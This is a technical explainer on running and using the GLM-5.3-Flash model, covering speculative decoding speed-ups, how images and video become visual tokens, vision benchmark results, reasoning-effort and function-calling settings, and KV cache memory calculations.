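If a round of drafting and checking yields *L* tokens on average and takes *c* times as long as an ordinary decoding step, the speed-up is *L*/*c*. In a simple model, the main model accepts each guess with the same probability *a*, provided that it accepted the ones before. With *k* guesses, the acceptance length is

*L* = 1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ

The table assumes that *a* is 0.7 and that each guess adds 15% to the time of a round.

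| Guesses *k* | Tokens per round *L* | Relative time *c* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.15 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| 7 | 3.14 | 2.05 | 1.53 |

Each additional guess helps less, because it counts only if all the earlier ones were right, while the work of checking keeps growing. Checking takes relatively more work in a mixture-of-experts model. If routing were random, six tokens would need about 45 different routed experts in each layer, compared with 8 for one token.

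Three developers measured the draft layer's effect on output speed for single requests, each using a version of GLM-5.3-Flash with four-bit experts. The tests in *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0* and in Morishige's *I tried running GLM-5.3-Flash 320B on 2 DGX Spark units* used vLLM on a pair of DGX Sparks, Nvidia's desktop AI computers. HelixML used SGLang on four RTX PRO 6000 cards.

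| Test | Guesses | Tokens per second without drafting | With drafting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DGX Sparks, prose | 5 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 1.34 |
| Two DGX Sparks, code | 5 | 14.6 | 24.7 | 1.69 |
| Two DGX Sparks, structured text | 5 | 14.6 | 30.3 | 2.08 |
| Two DGX Sparks, Morishige | 3 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 1.81 |
| Two DGX Sparks, Morishige | 4 | 14.6 | 24.1 | 1.65 |
| Two DGX Sparks, Morishige | 5 | 14.6 | 22.6 | 1.55 |
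| Four RTX PRO 6000, HelixML | up to 5 | 63.7 | 82.8 | 1.30 |

The speedup depends more on the kind of text than on any setting. Code and structured text contain many predictable tokens, such as closing brackets and repeated names, so more of the draft layer's guesses succeed. The forum post reports an acceptance length of about 2.55. If that figure applies to code, each round took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step.

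vcruz305 counted the accepted guesses directly, on one DGX Spark with a copy compressed to about three bits per parameter. The main model accepted 45 of 66 guesses. With three guesses per round, that makes 22 rounds and about three tokens per round, though one answer of some 64 tokens is a very small sample.

The best number of guesses also depends on the hardware. SGLang's guide recommends five for most processors but three for Google's TPU7x, where five made the check slower without increasing the acceptance length. Nvidia's recipe for eight H200 processors uses seven.

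A separate 2.2 GB draft network, DFlash2, can replace the built-in layer and proposes a whole block of tokens at once. In Morishige's programming tasks it reached 27.7 tokens per second, compared with about 22 for the built-in layer. Its licence rules out commercial use, and its speed seems to depend on how the main model is compressed. In Morishige's general speed test, it dropped from 30.8 to 25.6 tokens per second when a differently compressed copy of the main model replaced the first one.

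### Why busy servers may turn drafting off

Guesses add little time only while the hardware has spare capacity. In vLLM's timings on four Nvidia GB300 processors, one ordinary decoding step for 32 simultaneous requests took 11.11 milliseconds. A round for 8 requests with three guesses each, which also puts 32 tokens through the main model, took 11.61 milliseconds. A guess therefore takes about as much processing time as a token for another user, but only the guess can be rejected.

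vLLM ran this test on random text, which says little about acceptance. The table therefore assumes that each round yields 2.5 tokens per request.

| Requests | Guesses per request | Time per round | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 7.23 ms | 138 | 1,110 |
| 8 | 3 | 11.61 ms | 215 | 1,720 |
| 32 | 0 | 11.11 ms | 90 | 2,880 |
| 16 | 3 | 14.72 ms | 170 | 2,720 |
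| 64 | 0 | 13.92 ms | 72 | 4,600 |

With eight requests to serve, drafting raises both the speed for each user and the server's total output. With 64 requests waiting, the server produces far more in total if it generates one token per step for all of them than if it drafts for 16. SGLang's settings for this model likewise turn drafting on for low latency and leave it off as the starting point for high throughput.

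Small machines can reach this point early. In Morishige's test with three guesses, drafting raised the speed of a single request by 81%, but the combined speed of two simultaneous requests by only 8%. With five guesses, the combined speed of two requests fell by 4%. HelixML found no gain at eight requests, with combined speed slipping from 183.8 to 182.1 tokens per second, and left drafting off.

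Some of these losses may come from settings. HelixML's server processed only four requests at a time and queued the rest. *GLM-5.3-Flash + DFlash2 on SGLang* first reported that a second request added almost no throughput with drafting on, but later attributed this to a configured limit. The memory set aside for KDA states had also capped the server at two simultaneous requests. After that memory was enlarged, twelve requests together reached 83.5 tokens per second with drafting, compared with 55.0 in an earlier run without drafting. The KV cache format had also changed, so drafting does not explain the whole difference.

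An operator who promises each user a minimum speed may need drafting even on a busy server. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* compares Z.ai's earlier models with and without drafting on Nvidia B200 processors. At 41 tokens per second per user, drafting raised each processor's output from 1,174 to 1,491 tokens per second. At 55 tokens per second per user, drafting raised output from 520 to 1,249, because a server without drafting can reach that speed only by handling few users at once. But at another operating point, the server without drafting produced 28% more.

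## How the model takes in images and video

The language model works with one vector for each token, so the vision encoder first converts a picture into a series of such vectors.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The separate encoder file that vcruz305 published contains a patch embedding, 24 layers and a merger. A picture passes through them as follows.

1. The image processor, a program outside the network, resizes the picture slightly and cuts it into small square patches.
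2. The patch embedding multiplies the colour values of each patch by a matrix, which gives one vector per patch.
3. The 24 layers process these vectors with attention and feed-forward steps. In encoders of this kind, each patch can usually draw on all the others in the picture, whereas a text token can draw only on earlier ones.
4. The merger combines each square of neighbouring patches into one vector of 4,096 numbers, which is a visual token.

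The number of visual tokens depends on the patch size and on how many patches the merger combines. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the defaults for one of Zhipu's recent image processors as patches of 14 × 14 pixels, merged in 2 × 2 blocks, so each visual token covers 28 × 28 pixels. *GLM-4.6V-Flash / preprocessor_config.json* (2026), danielplominski's copy of the settings for an earlier Zhipu vision model, has the same values.

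GLM-5.3-Flash probably keeps these values. According to vLLM's *glm4 1v*, the older models and GLM-5.3-Flash use the same code to work out how many places an image needs, although that code could also handle other patch sizes. Anyone with the download can check `patch_size` and `merge_size` in the image processor's settings. If the patches were 16 pixels wide, all the counts below would be about 23% lower.

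The processor rounds each side of an image to the nearest multiple of 28, so it stretches a screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to 1,932 × 1,092. The resized image contains 138 × 78 = 10,764 patches. The merger turns every four patches into one visual token, which gives 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens.

| Picture | Size in pixels | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture | 500 × 500 | 324 |
| Frame of 720p video | 1,280 × 720 | 1,196 |
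| Full-HD screenshot | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,691 |
| A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch | 1,240 × 1,754 | 2,772 |
| 4K screenshot, without a size limit | 3,840 × 2,160 | 10,549 |

The GLM-4.6V-Flash settings also limit the size of a picture through a value called `longest_edge`. Despite its name, this value is a number of pixels, according to vLLM, and it applies to height × width × number of frames. If a still picture counts as two identical frames, the limit is 6,144 visual tokens. A 4K screenshot would then shrink to about 2,900 × 1,600 pixels, which could make small print illegible. GLM-5.3-Flash may have a different limit.

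A full-HD screenshot takes up only 0.26% of the context window, but an agent that takes one after every action would fill the window with 389 of them, even without any text. DeepSeek's rival vision model needs far less space per image. DeepSeek bills each image as at most 384 tokens, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmark vs Gemini, DeepSeek & GPT-5.6* by Eden AI, a company that sells access to many models.

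### How visual tokens join the text

The chat template marks where each image begins and ends and puts a placeholder between the markers. The software repeats the placeholder so that there is one for each visual token, then replaces the placeholders' vectors with the encoder's output. Video uses the same placeholder but different start and end markers, according to vLLM. The visual tokens then go through the same layers, routers and experts as text.

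The language model receives the image as a single sequence of tokens, normally row by row. In the screenshot above, each token is 69 places before the one directly below it. Hugging Face's *Glm4vMoe* documents the multimodal form of rotary position encoding that GLM-4.5V, a Zhipu vision model from July 2025, uses to handle this. GLM-5.3-Flash has no rotary encoding in its language layers, so information about position in the image must come from the encoder's vectors or from what the KDA layers derive from token order.

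Sparse attention also affects images, because a sparse layer attends to about 2,048 tokens at a time, fewer than the 2,691 in one full-HD screenshot. The indexer's groups of four tokens would correspond to strips of 112 × 28 pixels. The selected tokens change with each word of the answer, so the model can still work through a screen piece by piece, but comparing details across a crowded screen in a single step is harder.

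### How much detail survives in a long video

According to SGLang's guide, the processor takes two frames from each second of video and limits video input to 240,000 visual tokens. Zhipu's earlier encoders process frames in pairs, and each pair produces as many visual tokens as one image. If GLM-5.3-Flash does the same, a 720p video uses 1,196 visual tokens per second and reaches the limit after about 200 seconds.

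The processor reduces a longer video to fit, without an error message. In the related code that vLLM describes, the limit applies to all frames together, so at a fixed two frames per second, each frame has to shrink as the video gets longer. The table shows the effect on a 720p video, ignoring the final rounding to multiples of 28 pixels.

| Length of video | Frames taken | Visual tokens per second | Approximate frame size in pixels |
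|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 1,196 | 1,280 × 720 |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 400 | 747 × 420 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 67 | 305 × 171 |
| 3 hours | 21,600 | 22 | 176 × 99 |

In an hour-long video, the model can probably tell who is on screen but probably can't read a slide full of text. A user who needs that detail can send a clip of the relevant minutes or individual frames as images. In a video of any length, the model can miss an event shorter than half a second because it can fall between two frames.

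The limit is still eight times that of an older GLM vision model, whose settings file, *video preprocessor config*, allows 47,040,000 pixels over all frames, or 30,000 visual tokens. The software also adds a text timestamp for each pair of frames, or about one per second. The timestamps help the model identify when something happens, but they use some additional tokens.

### Whether the model processes sound

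GLM-5.3-Flash does not process the sound of a video. Z.ai's documentation lists video, images, text and files as input, and Nvidia's catalogue entry lists text, images and video. The published weights also have no part that could process sound, since vcruz305 matched every block of parameters to either the language model or the vision encoder.

Even so, Z.ai's documentation says the model can understand speech and tell speakers apart when it edits video. The claim applies to "an Agent environment", where the model can call other programs. A speech-recognition program can transcribe the speech for the model to read alongside the frames.

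A test by 智东西 fits this explanation. The outlet uploaded a 48-minute talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng to ZCode, Z.ai's programming tool, and asked for a collection of the best quotes. In 57 minutes, GLM-5.3-Flash produced a video of 17 clips with accurate Chinese subtitles, and the working folder contained a transcript. When the model receives the same video directly, without such tools, it bases its answer on the pictures and any text visible in them.

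The list of inputs also includes "File", but the network accepts only text and visual tokens, so other software has to convert a PDF or spreadsheet into text or images first. Z.ai's documentation does not describe how its service does this.

### What "natively multimodal" means

The simplest way to give a language model vision is to attach a vision encoder to a finished text model. *GLM-5.2-Vision (NVFP4)* does this with GLM-5.2, which accepts only text. It takes the encoder from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and trains only a small connecting network of 49.5 million parameters, which translates the encoder's vectors into ones that GLM-5.2 can use. The language model's 744 billion parameters stay unchanged.

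This takes little compute and cannot harm the model's performance on text. However, the language model never learns from images, so it can use only the visual information that the connecting network converts into a form the language model already handles. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, another model of this type, correctly answered 468 of 900 questions (52.0%) on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images.

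Z.ai included images and video in GLM-5.3-Flash's pre-training corpus of 30 trillion tokens. When the model predicts text that follows a picture, training also uses its errors to adjust the language model's parameters. This lets attention and the experts adapt to visual tokens alongside text from the start.

It is hard to say how much this improves the model, because Z.ai has published no comparison with an otherwise identical model that gained vision later. Its chart also has no MMMU score to compare with the 52.0%. One of Eden AI's tables mislabels the model's score of 80.5 on MMVU, a video test, as an MMMU score.

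Z.ai has also not disclosed

- what share of the 30 trillion tokens is visual, or how it counts an image in tokens
- how many images and hours of video the corpus contains, and where they come from
- whether images were present throughout pre-training or only in part of it
- whether the encoder is new or comes from an earlier Zhipu model.

### Whether it is the first in its series

Zhipu released GLM-4.5V, a vision model that handles images, video, documents and screen operation, a year before GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports tests on 42 public benchmarks, including two on turning designs into web code, so Zhipu had already worked on visual coding. But GLM-4.5V belongs to an older series, and Zhipu built it on a text model, GLM-4.5-Air.

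GLM-5V-Turbo, which Zhipu released earlier in 2026, is a more serious counterexample to Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3-Flash is the series' first natively multimodal model. It belongs to the GLM-5 generation and accepts images, and Zhipu described its agent abilities as natively multimodal. But Zhipu started from a language-only model, GLM-5-Turbo, so Z.ai's claim is correct if "natively" refers to how the company trained the base model.

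### How Z.ai trained the model to check its own work

In web design or game development, code can run without errors and still produce a bad result. Suppose a model writes a sign-up page on which a cookie notice covers the "Continue" button. An automatic test that looks for the button in the code passes, but a screenshot shows the problem at once. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash to work in a loop that catches such faults:

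1. The model writes code and calls a tool that runs it.
2. The tool returns a screenshot of the result, which the encoder turns into visual tokens.
3. The model compares the screenshot with the request or a reference picture and lists what is wrong.
4. It changes the code and repeats the process.

According to Z.ai's documentation, the company generated training examples that require the model to inspect and improve its own output. For web pages, Z.ai also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the more successful kinds of attempt. Software agents then checked the pages by following the steps of real users, so a page had to both look right and work when clicked through. Z.ai has not disclosed how many examples it generated or how it scored the attempts.

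In tests by the outlet 智东西, the model successfully used screenshots to check its own work. When asked for a website in the style of an existing one, it built the site and checked it one screenshot at a time in about 35 minutes, and it found and moved a glowing sphere that covered the slogan. While building a submarine game, it took screenshots during play to check the oxygen supply, the searchlight and how fish reacted. It was less accurate when it worked mainly from a video of a battle game, where it reproduced the characters' special abilities but got some of the damage and attack rules wrong.

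These examples show that the model can find and correct visible faults, but not how often it succeeds. Z.ai has not published results for the same tasks without the screenshots, which would show how much the loop helps. Many sample prompts in its documentation also include explicit instructions to perform the checks. The one for a 3D scene specifies at least four rounds of building, rendering and correcting. Users should probably include similar instructions and not rely on the model to start checking by itself.

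### How well it does on vision tests

Z.ai published vision scores in a chart, which Eden AI reproduces as a table. Five of the six tests have scores for all the rival models:

| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Vision-Exp | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning, with tools (scientific charts) | 89.4 | 80.4 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Chartography, with tools (charts) | 78.0 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
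| BabyVision (basic visual puzzles) | 53.4 | 35.1 | 46.8 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| MVBench (short videos) | 77.8 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| MMVU (specialist questions about videos) | 80.5 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 82.3 |

GLM-5.3-Flash leads on Chartography and is close to the best on CharXiv. It also has the highest reported score on OfficeQA Pro, 62.4. However, Z.ai gives no Gemini result for that test, and Eden AI marks the rivals' scores with warning signs. Gemini 3.7 Flash is ahead on both video tests and leads by 17.5 points on BabyVision, which depends more on perception than on knowledge.

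In the two chart tests, models could use tools, such as code that enlarges part of an image, so the scores measure more than the encoder. DeepSeek's model does not accept video, so its video scores must come from still frames. For BabyVision, Z.ai enlarged the images until the shorter side had at least 1,500 pixels, which it says it also did for the other models. This increases a 500 × 500 picture from 324 visual tokens to 2,916. Users who send small pictures unchanged may get worse results. The model card gives no such details for the other five vision tests.

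An independent test by Roboflow (2026), a computer-vision software company, is much less favourable. Roboflow gives all models the same real-world images and compares their answers with known correct ones. In the 19 November results, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 55.8% overall and ranked 54th of 73 models. The leader, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 91.0%.

| Roboflow task, at low reasoning effort | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
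| Identifying what an image shows | 84.4% | 40 of 73 |
| Counting objects | 55.4% | 51 of 73 |
| Reading text | 55.4% | 48 of 57 |
| Visual reasoning | 51.0% | 49 of 73 |
| Marking where objects are | 33.1% | 65 of 73 |

The model is much better at identifying things than at locating them. On the reading task, it scored 81.5% for transcribing text but only 18.6% for marking where the text is. The lack of position encoding in the language layers could contribute to this gap, and so could a mismatch between the coordinate format that Roboflow expects and the one the model learned. No published experiment separates these possible causes.

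High reasoning effort raised the visual reasoning score to 59.6% but left reading at 55.3%, and each reading answer took 24 seconds instead of 11. Transcription fell to 72.2%. More reasoning evidently cannot recover details that the model misread in the image. Roboflow ran each task only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the location scores are too far behind for chance to explain. Roboflow plans to repeat the test three times.

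Based on Z.ai's scores, Eden AI recommends the model for invoices, forms and scanned documents. But in Roboflow's tests, the model got only 47.4% right when it had to read a single value from an image, so a business that wants to process invoices should test the model on its own documents first.

The weakness in locating things could also make the model worse at operating a computer, where a click has to hit the right spot. Zhipu tested GLM-4.5V on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which measure this kind of work, but the chart for GLM-5.3-Flash includes neither benchmark.

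### What can go wrong in practice

GLM-5.3-Flash produces only text. It can write instructions for a video editor or code that draws a picture, but other programs have to create the video or image.

Some ways of running the model do not accept images or video, even though the weights include the encoder. The command builder in vLLM's guide selects a text-only front end (the part that receives requests), so operators who need vision have to switch to the Python version. A faster vLLM mode for the experts on Nvidia H200 processors also accepts only text. The example command in vLLM's *GLM5.3 Flash*, a guide for Huawei's Ascend chips, allows one image per request and no video. SGLang's developers checked images but not video on AMD's MI355X.

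Missing software or files can cause similar problems. SGLang needs the torchcodec library to read video. The GGUF format, used on personal computers, keeps the encoder in a separate file, and Backpack, which publishes a GGUF version, warns that image input does not work without that file.

Processing images also takes memory outside the model. *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0* reports that the operating system shut down the program preparing images and video when its memory use reached 15.7 GB.

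Long videos can slow down other users. A video at the 240,000-token limit gives the encoder about 960,000 patches to process, and a server that runs everything together may have to interrupt answers it is already generating. When SGLang's developers sent several long videos at once to a server with four Nvidia GB300 processors, the longest pause between two tokens of an answer was 5.53 seconds. That is long enough for about 500 steps at the 11 milliseconds per step that vLLM measured for 32 text requests, also on four GB300s.

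Running the encoder as a separate program on the same four processors cut the longest pause to 1.79 seconds. Some delay is expected because both programs share the hardware and the language model still has to process all the visual tokens as part of the prompt. Z.ai's own service runs the encoder on separate chips, so encoding a long video does not take computing time from the chips that generate answers.

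## How to set reasoning effort and call functions

GLM-5.3-Flash writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning is made of ordinary tokens, which take time to generate and are billed as output. A developer can influence how long the reasoning is but can't turn reasoning off. After reasoning, the model can also output a request for the developer's program to run a function, such as one that looks up an order.

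### How the effort setting works

According to vLLM, the chat template states the reasoning effort (low, high or max) in a line it adds to the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the conversation. It also ends the prompt with a marker that opens a reasoning block, so the first token the model generates is part of that block. The model writes a closing marker when it finishes reasoning, then writes the answer.

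The effort setting is therefore only a line of text. It doesn't change the parameters or the number of experts per token. It also doesn't set a token budget, so two responses at the same level can differ greatly in length. The only hard limit is `max_tokens`, which covers the reasoning and the answer together.

vLLM suggests low for simple questions, high for a balance of depth and speed, and max for hard mathematics, planning and agents. Max is the default, and the template also falls back to it for any value other than low or high. A developer who sends "medium" to save money can thus get the longest reasoning without any error message.

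Changing the reasoning effort level in the middle of a conversation makes the server process nearly the whole conversation again. The effort line is in the system prompt, and the server can reuse cached data only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one.

### Whether reasoning can be switched off

Z.ai's documentation says that thinking cannot be disabled and that `thinking.type` accepts only `enabled`. But SGLang's guide says users can turn thinking off by adding `"thinking": false` to the template options.

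Z.ai is right, judging by what happened with GLM-5.3, which has the same text settings. A user on Hugging Face sent it `enable_thinking: false`, a switch that works with GLM-5.2. The model still reasoned, but the reasoning appeared in the answer. A reply explained that GLM-5.3's template ignores the switch and the model has no non-thinking mode. The switch evidently changed only how the serving software sorted the output.

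For GLM-5.3-Flash, vLLM's guide for Ascend chips warns against both spellings of the switch because they may lower output quality. SGLang's instruction is probably left over from an earlier model. Developers who want short reasoning should set the effort to low, as Z.ai recommends in *GLM-5.3*, its documentation page for the larger model. Requests to GLM-5.3 with thinking disabled fail on Z.ai's own service.

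### How many levels there are

The model has three reasoning effort levels, although some services list more. Doubleword, which hosts the model, offers six: minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Unless Doubleword translates the extra names before they reach the template, even "minimal" would produce max effort.

Other software rejects unknown levels. Users on Hugging Face reported that requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, failed when the tool was set to an effort level the model doesn't support. One user asked Z.ai to change the template so that medium is treated as high and xhigh as max. The maintainers promised to discuss the change and suggested setting the level through Claude Code's `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` variable in the meantime.

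An old chat template can also cause problems. Z.ai replaced the file soon after the release and asked on Hugging Face that anyone who had downloaded it before 00:30 Beijing time on 27 August download it again. One faulty version had lost image support, which Z.ai then restored. A current `chat_template.jinja` should contain the `reasoning_effort` setting and the placeholders for images and video.

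### Recommended settings

Z.ai recommends these values for its own service:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `temperature` | 1 | Leaves the token probabilities unchanged |
| `top_p` | 0.95 | Excludes the least likely tokens |
| `reasoning_effort` | `max` | Gives the longest reasoning |
| `thinking.type` | `enabled` | The only accepted value |
| `thinking.clear_thinking` | `false` | Keeps reasoning from earlier turns |
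| `stream` and `tool_stream` | `true` | Send answers and function calls piece by piece |

The exact top-p value probably matters little. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai used 1 instead of 0.95 for most of that model's programming tests.

A low `max_tokens` does more harm, because the model can reach the limit while reasoning and never answer. One Hugging Face user sent a greeting with a limit of 100 tokens and got 100 tokens of reasoning and no answer. Baidu, which also hosts the model, advises a limit of at least 2,048. Even that may be too low at max effort. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, measured 89 seconds until the first token of the answer and an output speed of 52 tokens per second, which suggests about 4,600 tokens of reasoning. Some of vLLM's example requests allow only 256 or 512 tokens at the default effort, so developers who copy them should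 raise the limit. Z.ai's service allows up to 128,000 output tokens.

### How a function call works

The model calls a function by writing a request in a fixed format. It can't run the function itself, so the developer's program controls whether the function runs.

1. The developer sends a description of each function along with the conversation. It gives the function's name, purpose and arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
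2. The template writes these descriptions into the prompt and explains how to format a call.
3. The model reasons and then writes the function's name, followed by the name and value of each argument, with markers around each part.
4. The tool parser, a part of the serving software, finds the markers and turns the text into a structured entry called `tool_calls`.
5. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back.
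6. The model continues with an answer or another call.

The format in step 3 comes from *chat template.jinja*, the template on Hugging Face for an earlier model, GLM-5.1. It probably still applies, because vLLM and SGLang both read GLM-5.3-Flash's calls with the `glm47` parser, apparently named after the older GLM-4.7.

### An example that starts from a screenshot

Suppose a customer uploads a screenshot of an online shop's order page. It lists a jacket with order number 48213 and shoes with order number 48219. The shop's program offers the model one function:

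```json
{
  "name": "get_delivery_date",
  "description": "Look up when an order will arrive",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"order_number": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["order_number"]
  }
}
```

The first message contains an `image_url` part with the screenshot, as either a web address or encoded image data, and a text part with the customer's question about when the jacket will arrive.

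The model's reply has three fields. The `reasoning_content` field contains text that matches each item to its order number and ends with the need to look up the jacket. The `content` field, meant for the answer, is empty. The `tool_calls` field contains the function's name, an identifier such as `call_1`, and the arguments `{"order_number": "48213"}`.

The program looks up the order and sends a second request. This request repeats the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and call, and adds a message with the role `tool`, the identifier `call_1` and the result, `{"date": "2026-12-11"}`. The model then writes in `content` that the jacket should arrive on Friday, 11 December.

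In the second turn, the customer asks about the shoes. The program adds this question to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. The model calls the same function with order number 48219, which it identified in its earlier reasoning, and the program returns the date as before.

The program should check the model's arguments before it runs a function. The Hugging Face user who got no answer at 100 tokens also tested a weather function that required both a city and a country, and the model supplied only the city. A program can return an error message as the function's result so that the model can try to correct the call.

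### Why to keep earlier reasoning

If the program sets `clear_thinking` to true, the template drops the reasoning from before the customer's latest message. In the example, the model would have to find the shoes' order number in the screenshot again, which is easy. But in a long programming job, the reasoning may be the only record of why the model rejected a fix. Without it, the model could try the same fix again.

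GLM-5.1's template always keeps reasoning written after the latest user message, so a series of function calls within one turn keeps its reasoning whatever the value of `clear_thinking`. The template keeps older reasoning only if `clear_thinking` is explicitly false. False is the default in GLM-5.3's template, according to its model card, and probably in GLM-5.3-Flash's too.

A program that stores only the visible answers loses the reasoning, whatever the setting, because the template can keep only what it receives. The program should therefore send back each `reasoning_content` field unchanged. Some software calls this field `reasoning`, as the responses posted on Hugging Face show.

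Keeping the reasoning also helps the server reuse its cache, because removing a passage changes the prompt from that point on, but old reasoning fills the context window. The GLM-5.3 model card recommends setting `clear_thinking` to true for ordinary chat, which makes sense when the questions are mostly independent of each other. For agents and programming, false is the better choice.

### How a missing parser shows itself

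The serving software needs one parser to separate the reasoning from the answer and another to recognise function calls. If either is missing, the model still works, but its output appears in the wrong place.

| What the program receives | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer together in `content`, with a closing marker between them | No reasoning parser |
| A function call as plain text in `content`, and no `tool_calls` | No tool parser |
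| Reasoning but no answer, and the finish reason `length` | `max_tokens` is too low |
| A statement that the model has no such function, although the request describes it | Possibly an old template or faulty serving software |

Without a reasoning parser, the output contains no opening marker because that marker is already in the prompt, so custom code that looks for a pair of markers will fail. A missing tool parser can be harder to notice because the program may treat the text of the tool call as the final answer and stop.

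SGLang's generated commands turn on both the reasoning parser and the tool-call parser. With vLLM, operators have to add `--reasoning-parser`, `--tool-call-parser` and `--enable-auto-tool-choice`, the last of which lets the model decide when to make a call. The single-server commands in the Ascend guide leave out all three options, and the guide mentions only in its list of common questions that function calling needs them. vLLM's main guide calls the reasoning parser `glm47`, while the Ascend guide and SGLang call it `glm45`.

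Some failures have causes other than the parser. The day after the release, the Hugging Face user's vLLM server returned reasoning that included a plan to call the weather function, followed by an answer stating that no such function was available. Another reply contained long stretches of nonsense in several languages. Updating the template didn't solve the problems, but switching to SGLang greatly reduced the language mixing and produced a function call, so the early vLLM software was probably at least partly at fault.

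### What each level costs and gains

Z.ai compares effort levels on Z.ai Code Bench, its private test of programming agents. GLM-5.3-Flash beats GLM-5.2 at every level, according to Z.ai's documentation, and scores 29.0 at max. The text of the documentation gives no scores for low and high and no token counts. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai's documentation gives both:

| Model and effort | Z.ai Code Bench score | Output tokens per task |
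|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, max | 34.5% | about 75,000 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 31.4% | about 50,000 |
| GLM-5.2, max | 23.4% | 96,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.5% | 120,000 |

Raising the reasoning effort from high to max increases GLM-5.3's score by about a tenth and its output tokens by half. If GLM-5.3-Flash also uses about 25,000 extra tokens per task, they would cost little more than one cent at its usual price of $0.50 per million output tokens. The extra time may matter more, since generating them would take eight minutes at 52 tokens per second.

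Low effort appears to reduce quality much more. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*, that model scores 32 at max effort and 23 at low, a drop of more than a quarter. The two tests measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a single curve from low to max. Still, they suggest that developers who want to save tokens on difficult work should try high before low.

Artificial Analysis measured GLM-5.3-Flash's token use at max effort. The model generated 124 million tokens across all the tests, 17% more than the median of 106 million for comparable models. It took 42.7 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13.8, so slower output accounts for much of the extra time.

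The 124 million output tokens cost about $62 at the listed price. The model also processed 9.74 billion input tokens, mostly because an agent resends its growing conversation at each step. These cost between about $290 and $1,460, depending on how many came from the cache at an 80% discount, so output made up between 4% and 18% of the bill. On long agent tasks, lower effort mainly saves time, although shorter reasoning also leaves less text to resend. On short questions, output makes up most of the cost, so lower effort saves a larger share of it.

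At max effort, the model can also fail to stop reasoning. A Hugging Face user reported this on a competition problem about sums of cubes, and the maintainers reproduced it. Another user said that low effort fixed the problem. The first user suspected that IndexPool's merging of keys was the cause. The fix doesn't settle this, because shorter reasoning also gives the indexer less text to search. Whatever the cause, operators can limit output tokens and repeat a request at a lower effort level if it reaches the limit before the answer begins.

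## How to work out the memory and hardware for a million-token context

A server that runs GLM-5.3-Flash needs memory for the weights, the KDA state and the KV cache. The weights take 328 GB in Z.ai's standard download, no matter how many people use the model. Each conversation adds a KDA state of fixed size, at most about 0.15 GB. It also adds a KV cache, which grows with every token and reaches about 12.5 GB when the context window is full.

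### The KV cache and the KDA state

Only the 11 sparse-attention layers add to the KV cache. Each stores 512 numbers for every token and an indexer key of 128 numbers for every four tokens. In BF16, the sum is

11 × (512 + 128/4) × 2 = 11,968 bytes per token

or about 12 kilobytes. Multiplied by 1,048,576 tokens, this gives 12.55 GB.

The KDA state always holds 34 × 64 × 128 × 128 numbers, or about 35.7 million. These take 71 MB at two bytes each or 143 MB at four. The sums below assume four bytes, as does *ReplaySSM*, which describes a faster way to run such layers. The short convolutions in the KDA layers also need their last three inputs, which add about 5 MB.

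| Tokens in the conversation | KV cache | KDA state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 MB | 143 MB | 155 MB |
| 8,192 | 98 MB | 143 MB | 241 MB |
| 131,072 | 1.57 GB | 0.14 GB | 1.71 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 12.55 GB | 0.14 GB | 12.69 GB |

In conversations of up to about 12,000 tokens, the KDA state is the larger of the two. A server with many short chats can therefore run out of room for states while it still has plenty of room for tokens.

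This calculation can be checked against a running server. On four AMD processors, vLLM reports room for 14.92 million tokens with FP8 weights and 8.87 million with BF16 weights. The BF16 weights take up about 79 GB more on each processor and leave room for 6.05 million fewer tokens, which works out to about 13 kilobytes per token. That is 9% above the calculated figure, possibly because of KDA states and unused space in the memory blocks.

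The check also shows that each processor holds the whole cache. Servers usually split a layer's heads among their processors, which also splits the KDA state because each head has its own matrix. But all the heads of a sparse layer read the same compressed vectors, so every processor needs a copy. A full conversation therefore takes up 12.5 GB on each of eight processors, or 100 GB in all, unless the software divides the cache another way.

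### The same sum for GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has exactly the same structure as GLM-5.2, according to LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持*. SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers for it, each of which stores 512 numbers per token plus 64 for position:

78 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 89,856 bytes per token

At 1,048,576 tokens, this comes to 94.2 GB before indexer data. Indexer keys would add another 21 GB if every layer stored its own. The real amount is smaller, because many layers in GLM-5.2 reuse the list of tokens that another layer's indexer selected, as Raschka explains. Those layers need no indexer keys.

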